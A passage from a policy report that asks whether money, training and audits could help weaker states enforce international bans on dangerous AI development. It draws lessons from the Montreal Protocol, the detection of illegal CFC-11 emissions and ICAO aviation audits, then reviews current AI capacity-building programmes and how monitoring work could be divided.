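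| Models without their safeguards | Direct use, theft or a leak | High | Allow access only at a secure site |
| Help with training advanced models | Building the forbidden system | High | Exclude it from assistance under a development ban |

Scher and colleagues suggest offering states access to AI infrastructure for permitted work as an inducement to join their agreement. This is the closest parallel to peaceful nuclear aid. A cluster that a donor provides for medical research can also train other models, and with 100 H100s it would reach the draft agreement's training limit in about nine and a half months. Instead of handing over hardware, a donor could offer computing time over the internet, which it could monitor and cut off.

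Capability testing is another concern, because testers and attackers need some of the same skills. An official who learns how to draw out a model's full hacking ability also learns how to hack with it. This is another reason for most states to leave the dangerous tests to better-equipped institutes.

The nuclear comparison overstates the risk of teaching general AI skills. Anyone with an internet connection can already get courses, research papers and capable open-weight models, so training civil servants would add little risk. But the comparison understates the risk of a leak, because an enrichment plant takes years to build and stays where it is, whereas a thief can copy a stolen model in hours. Donors should therefore worry less about whom they train than about which models and test materials they share.

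Refusing all technical help would also have a drawback. If Miller is right that civilian cooperation makes secret nuclear work easier to detect, something similar could apply to computing. A donor that runs a ministry's AI projects in its own data centre can see how much computing power they use, but it would not learn about chips the ministry bought from a smuggler.

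## Did money and audits bring weaker states into compliance on ozone and aviation?

In mid-2025 Somalia had still not named an office to carry out the chemical weapons treaty. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after promising not to. Training and money might fix a failure like Somalia's but would be useless against deliberate cheating. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about which is more common, and what assistance could do for an AI ban depends largely on the answer. Ozone protection and aviation safety are good tests because both regimes set detailed rules for private companies, checked the results and helped states that fell behind.

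### Unable or unwilling?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the required changes take time. Any state can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% is harder to keep because power stations and drivers have to cut their emissions. The state has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, which takes scientific judgement, competent officials and money. Most AI red lines would also require a state to regulate what others do, although a government could obey a ban on its own mass surveillance just by stopping.

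Chayes and Chayes cite the early Montreal Protocol as evidence. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the parties had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so they prefer clearer rules, assistance and openness.

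Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance may mean very little, because governments can choose easy treaties, just as a school orchestra can make few mistakes by choosing easy pieces. They therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

In one example of the problem, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%, so a deeper cut would need a harsher penalty.

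Their cases mostly involve capable states that cheated. Between the world wars, Japan built warships far above the limits it had announced. Rich countries kept trade barriers that violated their agreements because domestic industries wanted them. Training would not have helped in either case.

Oil tankers provide evidence for both sides. Until 1978, tankers dumped 3 to 30 times as much oil at sea as an international limit allowed. Governments then required them to install separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Inspectors could see the tanks, which fits Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on openness. But Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

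If Chayes and Chayes are right, violations should be concentrated in states without staff or money, and should fall when those states get help, even if nobody threatens them. If Downs and colleagues are right, violations should occur where they are profitable, including in capable states, and help should stop working once compliance becomes expensive, unless cheating is also penalized.

### Paying for the ozone phase-out

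The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to phase out CFCs. Industrial countries had to stop producing and using them, with small exceptions, by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays the extra cost of switching. For example, it can pay for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to use a different gas. Donors and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. For larger phase-out plans, the Fund pays in instalments, and it can withhold or reduce the money if a country misses its targets.

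The Fund also helps pay for national ozone offices, usually small teams that issue import licences, collect data and arrange training for customs officers and refrigeration technicians. Their staff meet counterparts from neighbouring countries in regional networks, so an official who has never run a licensing system can ask someone who has. The grants for a small country are typically only tens of thousands of dollars a year, but they continue after a project ends, as funding for an AI authority would need to.

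According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund has granted $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. Over 35 years, that is about $130 million a year, less than a third of what the chips in one 20-megawatt AI data centre might cost.

The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group, says developing countries are also ahead of schedule in ending the use of HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs. But it warns that reported production of HCFCs has exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. The excess may have gone into stockpiles or unreported use.

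Countries have also started well on reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs are refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and use peaked in 2023. The Fund has approved initial national plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million per country.

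In 1996, Downs and colleagues called the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification and companies were already prepared to make them. But no CFC limit applied to developing countries yet. The later limits were harder to meet for these countries, which were still building up their use of refrigerators and air conditioners, and most of them complied. This is good evidence that assistance can help countries comply with a demanding rule.

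The ozone case does not show that assistance alone is enough. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, other parties restricted its exports of these chemicals while donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology and prices have often done more than enforcement to promote cooperation. Once factories had switched to other chemicals, they had little reason to switch back. Nobody can observe how quickly developing countries would have given up CFCs without the Multilateral Fund.

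Money for the next stage is tighter. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The large leftover suggests that something besides a lack of donations was also slowing the work. In late 2025 EIA was already urging the Fund to spend more of its budget.

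Donors and recipients also disagree about what the money is for. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* explains that donors wanted the panel to estimate only the cost of meeting treaty obligations, while developing countries wanted it to include other work. An AI treaty would probably face the same dispute, with donors offering to pay for chip registers and recipients asking for computing power.

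### How scientists caught the CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no new production since 2010, so the remaining emissions should have come mainly from old foam and equipment and declined slowly.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. Natural processes destroy about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so scientists can estimate emissions from how quickly the concentration falls. The team calculated that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again. The concentration had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and polluted air reaching Hawaii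 suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, narrowed the search in 2019. CFC-11 concentrations measured at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan jumped when the wind came from certain directions, and the team used weather models to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

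This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The source of the rest is uncertain because the stations could not detect regional emissions from most of Africa, South America and large parts of Asia. The team found no significant increase in the other regions it could observe, but a similar factory in an area without stations could have gone undetected.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and worked well. The Fund had earlier approved $150 million to help China close its CFC factories. That money paid to close known producers, but it could not stop others from secretly opening new plants.

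China inspected more than 1,000 companies, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. It reported seizing about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, compared with the 7,000 tonnes a year that the measurements implied. But in 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level, and that this decline accounted for a substantial part of the global drop.

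Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for this violation, since China could inspect a thousand companies when it decided to. Profit drove the violation, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But other governments imposed no sanctions on China, and public exposure was apparently enough to make it act, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would predict. The companies did face penalties under Chinese law.

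Governments have been slow to fill the gaps in the network. In July 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three stations running, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In November the parties failed to agree on operating arrangements for countries that might host new stations. They also failed to adopt measures on licensing and illegal trade, although African states had proposed tools and training for customs officers, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

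Better measurements do not always produce a quick response, either. HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, is a stronger greenhouse gas than most HFCs. In 2019 its measured emissions exceeded reported emissions by 15,000 tonnes, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the mismatch between HFC reports and measurements was among the more contentious issues at the parties' 2025 meeting. A year later, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

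### Aviation audits and the loss of foreign markets

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards but cannot ground an airline. Each state has to license pilots, certify airlines, inspect aircraft and investigate accidents. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well states do this.

Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft and whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors. The state's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO publishes the scores and flags any "significant safety concern", its most serious finding. The state must then submit a plan to correct the problems. ICAO offers training and can recruit experts for the work, but recipient governments pay for much of this.

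Other countries penalize states that fall short of ICAO's standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign governments meet them. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Since 2006 the EU has published a list of banned airlines, which can include every airline that a country certifies. The US and EU make their own decisions, so a better ICAO score does not automatically restore access.

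The world average rose from about 60% in the early 2010s to nearly 70% a decade later. States tend to do better on legislation than on qualified staff, partly because airlines can offer inspectors higher pay. That pattern supports Chayes and Chayes, since a government can pass an aviation law faster than it can train and keep inspectors. Results in individual countries are more mixed.

| Country | Pressure | Help | Result |
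|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | EU banned all its airlines in 2007, US restricted them the same year | Australian safety programme | Score rose from about 45% in 2014 to 80% in 2017, EU lifted the last bans in 2018 |
| Thailand | ICAO flag in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights | British advisers, hired by Thailand | ICAO removed the flag in 2017, US restored full access in 2025 |
| Nepal | EU banned all its airlines in 2013 | Foreign advice and training | Score reached about 70% in 2022, EU ban still in force in 2025 |
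| Democratic Republic of Congo | EU has banned almost all or all its airlines since 2006 | ICAO and donor projects | EU ban still in force in 2025 |

Thailand responded quickly because tourism and several large airlines depended on foreign access. It created a new regulator within months and made its airlines recertify. Indonesia took longer. Its audit score jumped only after years of both pressure and help, so the timing is hard to attribute to either one.

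Nepal's main remaining problem is that the same authority regulates aviation and runs the airports, so it partly supervises itself. Fixing this takes little technical skill. The EU has pressed Nepal to separate the two roles, but the necessary bills have repeatedly stalled in parliament, and more training for inspectors would not change that. In Congo, by contrast, weak institutions and conflict make supervision difficult. Few Congolese airlines would fly to Europe even if the EU let them, so a ban does less harm to such a country than to Thailand.

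No published study seems to have separated the effect of help from that of pressure. This would be hard because the states that lose market access are often the ones that get the most help. A researcher could compare states with similar audit scores and similar assistance, only some of which had airlines flying to Europe or the United States. The country cases suggest but do not prove that pressure works best on governments that have something to lose and can get help.

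The scores also measure a government's supervision rather than safety itself. Four months after the EU lifted its last bans on Indonesian airlines, a Lion Air jet crashed and killed 189 people. Investigators found serious design faults in Boeing's flight-control software, as well as maintenance failures. A state can answer an auditor's questions well and still miss a danger introduced by a foreign manufacturer. An AI authority that relied on a foreign developer's tests would have the same weakness.

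### Which conditions would hold for AI?

Assistance with ozone and aviation rules worked best when governments or companies already had a reason to comply but lacked the means. It worked less well when breaking the rules was profitable or when the remedy threatened someone powerful. Success depended on four conditions, which AI red lines only partly meet.

Companies could give up CFCs because other chemicals did the same job. Some AI bans would leave good substitutes too. Few customers need a chatbot that copies itself without permission, so a developer could remove that ability and keep selling the product. A ban on training above a compute limit is harder, because developers want larger models for what smaller ones cannot do. A modest saving on foam was enough to bring CFC-11 back after it was banned, and the reward for building the most capable AI system could be far greater.

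The ozone treaty has two independent records, the tonnes that countries report and the concentration in the air. An illegal training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure, and chip and electricity records don't show what the chips computed. A treaty body could still measure how prepared each country is, as ICAO does for aviation. It could ask whether inspectors can enter a data centre without notice, or whether the authority can account for every registered chip. The answers would show where help is needed, but not whether anyone in the country had crossed a red line.

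**Willing industry.** A few large chemical companies made most CFCs, and some could profit from the replacements. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Airlines also benefit when their government supervises them well enough to open foreign markets. Data-centre operators similarly need a continuing supply of foreign chips, which exporters could make conditional on audits. Frontier AI developers have less reason to support a ban on their most valuable product. A chip embargo would also put little pressure on a country without data centres, much as the EU's airline ban does Congo little harm.

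Developing countries had until 2010 to abandon CFCs, and the chemistry hardly changed in the meantime. If algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given AI capability threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold over a ten-year grace period. A system that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train could then be trained on a single H100 in about 12 hours. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but even at 1.5-fold a year, 16 of these chips could do the work in about a month. Poorer states could safely have extra time to set up a licensing office or to report in full, but not ten extra years to stop forbidden training.

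The response to an AI violation would also have to be much faster, because a developer could finish a prohibited training run within weeks and copy the model abroad before the next meeting of the parties. Illegal CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before scientists exposed them, but the ozone layer could still recover because the harm built up gradually. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty can tolerate some violations, as police tolerate driving slightly above the speed limit, but they expect less tolerance where national security is at stake. A ban on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe would be at the strict end of that range.

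## What AI capacity building exists now, and does it serve enforcement?

National ozone offices could use outside money well because the Montreal Protocol gave them specific duties, such as licensing imports. No AI treaty sets such duties yet, so donors have mostly paid to help poorer countries use AI. As of December 2026, none of the main programmes appears to have a budget for testing dangerous capabilities or enforcing a prohibition. Several do train people and support institutions that could take on some of this work.

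### The proposed UN fund

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews. His report to the UN General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), had already described such a fund, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly in voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies. Technology platforms could also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions.

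There is no sign that anyone has paid into the fund. In September, Mills (2026) still wondered in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* whether it would ever have capital. Two months later in Bridgetown, Guterres said only that he had proposed the fund, according to WAM.

The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries, which have few experts, unreliable electricity and usually no national AI strategy, to those that can train large models of their own. The fund would spend two to four years moving countries from the lowest tier to the next, where universities or ministries have basic computing equipment and are trying out AI in health, education or farming. If it divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million.

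Most of this money would go to skills, computing power, data, models and national strategies. The plan also covers teaching legislators and regulators enough to write good AI laws. Its "monitoring and evaluation" means checking what the grants achieved, not checking chips or AI systems. The plan lists no funding for capability tests, chip registers or inspectors.

The fund would also concentrate on the wrong countries for enforcing a development ban. It prioritises the poorest states, but the most serious gaps in monitoring are probably in data-centre hubs such as Malaysia, which are well above the lowest tier. Guterres also suggests the fund could be temporary, with an exit strategy once it has met its goals, but a chip register needs permanent staff.

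### A network of training centres

The UN also supports a Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which began with a joint call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The countries included Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Rwanda and Vietnam. In November Guterres said the network had 27 centres in five regions. These may represent fewer than 27 countries, since Brazil nominated two universities.

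Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others. This could avoid one of the problems with Resolution 1540, where donors and recipients had no central list of offers. But matching also depends on recipients' requests, and the members have reported much more about courses than about requests met. They also give no budget for the network as a whole.

The best-documented results come from Women Elevate, a programme run by the Saudi centre, which aims to train 25,000 women in three years. In its first year, 29,000 registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished the 26-hour online course. The centre's head reported a completion rate of 89%, but 6,000 is only 21% of 29,000, so the reported rate must exclude most of those who registered. Kenya has used a version of the course to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The course prepares students for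 a Microsoft certificate in the basics of AI, which is useful for civil servants who have never worked with AI but would not qualify anyone to inspect a server room.

India already trains foreign officials on a larger scale. Its ITEC programme, which dates from 1964, offers about 10,000 fully funded places a year in nearly 400 courses. Only some are about AI, but the government plans to add more.

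### China's new organisation

China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024 and followed it that September with an action plan that offered developing countries training and joint research. Its largest step was founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026.

China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of WAICO by 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). News reports often give 29, the number of countries that signed the founding agreement on the first day, according to the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Tanzania, Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

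China was the first to ratify the agreement, in early November, and Russia accepted it later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but Russia's own decree took effect that day too, so the date may apply only to Russia. Either way, the members have begun to meet, starting with a summit in Beijing.

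WAICO's stated aims are wider international cooperation, better access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) and Russian government statements. Its planned work includes sharing technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Although safety is a stated aim, none of the listed activities involves model testing or inspections.

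China itself has made the clearest commitment. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, a tenth of the number India offers across all subjects. The announcements do not give a budget for WAICO itself.

### Western, African and private programmes

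In March 2024, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution, which called for helping developing countries gain access to AI. The US has since cut foreign aid. Its newer Pax Silica initiative aims to protect AI and chip supply chains from China, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The initiative is closer to controlling chips than anything the UN or China offers, but its purpose is to secure American supplies, not to help poorer states carry out a common rule.

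The EU plans to mobilise €200 billion of investment, the largest figure in Europe, but most of it is for Europe's own AI industry. A small course run by Germany's development agency, GIZ, is more relevant. Its five modules teach foreign officials to write procurement rules and assess how an algorithm would affect the public. The United Nations says more than 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because countries, rather than individual graduates, adopt strategies, and it does not measure whether anyone enforced a rule.

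The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, twenty times Guterres's target. The United Nations warns that several such announcements did not identify a funding source. It also warns that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. Multilateral development banks also pay for some AI projects, but the United Nations gives no total.

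Private donors have been more specific. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years, according to 24 часа's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*. About $400 million is for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for farming and $100 million for datasets in neglected languages. The United Arab Emirates has an AI development initiative for Africa and is discussing how its computing power could support projects there. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* reported that a white paper launched at the country's UN mission lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropists should pay for, but this is so far only a recommendation.

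### How much goes to testing and enforcement?

The table sorts the programmes by the activities their founders and donors describe. "None listed" means that the published plans do not mention the activity, though some centres or courses may still include it.

| Programme | Access to AI | Skills | General regulation | Testing models | Monitoring or enforcing bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | Main aim | Main aim | Strategies, advice on laws | None listed | None listed |
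| UN-backed network | Some sharing of resources | Main aim | Help with strategies | None listed | None listed |
| WAICO | Main aim | Courses, joint projects | Coordinating strategies | None listed | None listed |
| GIZ course | None listed | For officials | Main aim | Impact assessments only | None listed |
| Gates Foundation pledge | Main aim | Health workers, for example | None listed | None listed | None listed |

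Only the Gates Foundation's announcement shows what share of the money is set aside for testing or enforcement. Its four items add up to the whole $1 billion, so it has set aside nothing separately for either, although a health project might well test its own tools. The UN plan lists categories but no amounts. The published descriptions of WAICO, the network, the African fund and the development banks don't divide the money by purpose.

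Outside these programmes, the international network of AI safety institutes has included Kenya in joint tests, and arms-control bodies teach customs officers and legal drafters skills that would also apply to AI chips. But a government that wanted help finding AI chips on its territory would have no obvious place to apply.

### Access first or oversight first?

Many developing countries see exclusion from AI as the more urgent danger. Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry said that without fair sharing AI could bring "the widest unfathomable divide among countries". At WAICO's first summit, Iranian official Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models, and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Guterres has said that without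 investment many countries "will be logged out of the AI age".

The inequality they describe is large. Mills cites a figure from UN technology envoy Gill that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Leading speech-recognition systems get less than 6% of words wrong in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. In a country with these problems and no data centres to inspect, a health minister has good reason to put a clinic tool ahead of a data-centre inspectorate.

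Advocates of red lines who signed the Global Call set a deadline of the end of 2026 because they think AI systems could become too dangerous to control before governments finish debating them. On this view, a country gains little from wider access to AI if a system built elsewhere causes a catastrophe that reaches it too. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the scientific panel warned in July that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's abilities, which supports part of this argument.

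In a speech in Geneva that month, Guterres appealed for both worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In September he still called for the fund, but also spoke of "identifying when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. Governments that want access do not necessarily oppose oversight. Iran, for example, also proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics.

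The two priorities barely conflict for most uses of AI. A Yoruba speech tool or a crop-disease app would be legal under any seriously proposed red line. But the priorities do conflict over computing power. If the UN fund reached $3 billion and spent a tenth of it on chips, it could buy about 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or roughly 109 for each of the 92 vulnerable countries. Each country's cluster would be well above the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft and could complete a prohibited training run in about nine months, so an access programme would create 92 new sites to monitor.

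The UN's tiers also lead towards what a development ban would restrict, because countries reach the top tier by learning to train large models. The fund itself would not take countries nearly that far. But a government that accepts help with the lower tiers may expect to reach the higher ones, and it would probably see a compute limit as a broken promise unless donors explained the limit at the start.

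So whether access or oversight comes first should depend on the country. Malaysia, Brazil and other data-centre hubs already have the chips, so oversight is overdue there. In a country with hardly any chips, access can come first as long as donors track what they deliver. Putting oversight first there would also be difficult politically, because governments that got inspectors but no computers would have little reason to sign the treaty that required inspections.

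### Do these programmes deepen dependence on large companies?

Bradley McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN condemns the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that only those companies can supply. A country may build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the proposed fund accepts computing time, models and training from the same firms, he writes, it risks "reinforcing the very dependencies it intends to overcome".

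The UN's plan suggests that companies could offer their services cheaply, without making a profit, and gain access to new markets and skilled workers in return. Existing programmes fit this pattern. Women Elevate leads to a Microsoft certificate. Google and Microsoft are helping to fund work on African languages with the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI has joined the foundation in a $50 million commitment to train health workers in Rwandan clinics.

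The United Nations had already answered some of this. Its plan would put representatives of recipient countries on the fund's steering committee, have independent experts assess projects and make all contributions public. Smaller donors and civil society would have a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The plan also favours open-source models, which countries can adapt themselves, and a small amount of local computing equipment. Its defenders could add that a country with no access is hardly independent, since it must eventually buy from the same firms while knowing less about what it is buying.

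This answer is only partly convincing, because those rules would limit companies' influence over how the fund spends its money but can't create a rival to Nvidia. McNeil accepts that the UN has no power to redistribute control of the industry, so the UN could more easily meet his demand that it at least confront the contradiction than his larger one.

If a ministry's clinics depend on free computing time from one company, the country's regulator will hesitate to fine that company, which could withdraw the donation. Cash grants, or donations from several competing suppliers, would reduce this pressure. But reliance on foreign cloud services can make monitoring simpler, because a country that rents its computing power has few chips of its own to hide. To enforce a red line, a state needs enough independence to punish a violation, which is much less than it would need to build its own AI industry.

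### What the programmes would have to add

The cheapest addition would be a rule that any programme giving a country AI chips must record their serial numbers, pass the list to a named national office and require yearly proof that the chips are still there. The donor already has the delivery records, so even a country with no customs database would begin with an accurate register of donated chips. This would not find smuggled chips, but it would give officials practice with a real inventory before a treaty required one.

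The UN fund would need a separate budget for oversight, and permission to work in data-centre hubs as well as the poorest states. One per cent of $3 billion is $30 million, or about $326,000 for each vulnerable country, which might pay for a small team's training and first equipment. It would also need different measures of success. The United Nations recommends tying some payments to results, and mentions computing infrastructure, numbers of trained professionals and national strategies in a proposal for debt relief. A milestone for enforcement could be that an office can account for every AI chip it knows of, or answers a developer's warning within a day.

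To serve enforcement, the network of centres would need to bring customs services and regulators into its courses. A university such as IIT Madras, India's first centre, can teach officials to read a test report, but it has no right to enter a building or hold a shipment. Centres could also list specific jobs on their offer sheets, such as helping with a first chip count. Kenya belongs to both this network and the safety institutes' network, so it could pass on what its testers have learned.

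WAICO could reserve some of China's 5,000 training places. Five per cent would be 250 people, enough for a team of four or five in at least 50 countries. WAICO's members include Indonesia and Brazil, two of the hubs that worry American officials, so the courses could reach some of the places where they are needed. Using WAICO for verification would be much harder. None of its first 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and in November China was still inviting the United States to join. Washington would be unlikely to accept a finding by WAICO's inspectors that a Chinese-built data centre complied with the red lines, and Beijing would doubt an American inspector's report on an American one.

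GIZ's course needs the smallest change, since it already trains the officials who write AI rules. A sixth module could cover enforcing those rules, from entering a site and preserving logs to preparing a case. The trainers could run it now using an existing ban, such as a national law against social scoring, because the same steps would apply to a global red line later.

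## Who should do the monitoring, and who should pay?

A government could build its own office to enforce AI red lines, share specialists with its neighbours through a regional centre, or leave most of the technical work to outsiders. These outsiders would be an international inspectorate, the chip makers, and the United States and China, which have large intelligence services and control over chip supplies. Most states would probably do best to keep the legal powers at home, borrow specialists from a regional centre, and rely on outsiders for dangerous tests and for finding hidden sites.

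### Three ways to divide the work

| | National offices | Regional centres | Inspectorate, chip makers and leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to train staff | Perhaps a year or two, if neighbours agree | Days for chip supplies, years for an inspectorate |
| Cost | High, since every state needs every skill | Lower | Low for small states |
| Secrecy | Many offices to protect | A few offices to protect | Few offices, but rival powers share them |
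| Consent | Easy | Depends on relations between neighbours | Hard |
| Who might capture it | A large local investor | The host country | The great powers or the chip makers |

The main argument against a full national office in every state is that some states lack the skills to run one. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect the United States and China to build such regulators but argue that smaller or less developed states could not create or maintain them. They propose an International AI Organization that would monitor companies directly at the request of the state with jurisdiction over them. That state would save the cost of building an agency, keeping its methods up to date and protecting it from hackers. Other governments might also trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to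 a lift company's, since few people would trust a sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift.

A regional centre could employ one specialist in data-centre networks for a dozen countries, none of which has enough work for a full-time specialist. But a government may not want a neighbour's officials in its data centres, particularly if the two countries have a border dispute. The country hosting the centre could also pressure its staff when they inspect sites there. Members could reduce this risk by having inspectors from other countries lead those inspections.

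Chip makers and leading powers can act fastest. The American licensing rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its announcement, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But these actors can't yet do all the monitoring from a distance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the necessary tools, such as chips that measure their own work, are not ready.

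An inspectorate could fill some of the gap by visiting sites, but it needs a treaty and permission to enter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections only in the fifth phase of its plan, and only at the largest clusters. It also notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. Satellites are less useful for AI because they would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips.

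The need for secrecy limits what an international body can do in countries with frontier developers. An inspector who sees enough to judge a leading model might learn how to build one. Trager and colleagues, who mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets, therefore leave the most advanced companies to their home regulators. Even a technical standard could reveal secrets. If the international body suddenly cut its compute threshold tenfold, rivals might guess that someone had found a much more efficient algorithm.

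This solution would leave smaller countries dependent on American and Chinese regulators for the most important findings. It would also suit the companies, and two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Still, the secrecy problem is real. The IAEA handles a similar problem by showing sensitive intelligence to only a few staff, who sign confidentiality agreements, and by letting governments brief its director privately.

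### What a state cannot hand over

A visiting team can find an unregistered cluster in Kampala, but only Ugandan officials can lawfully cut its power and arrest its owner. Trager and colleagues' plan also leaves penalties to the home state, which would fully comply only if its authorities acted promptly on the monitors' findings.

A state therefore has to pass the law, issue orders, run prosecutions and protect whistleblowers itself. It also needs someone who can answer other governments at any hour. In a country with no large data centre, two full-time officials, one of them a lawyer, might be enough if they can call on police and customs officers.

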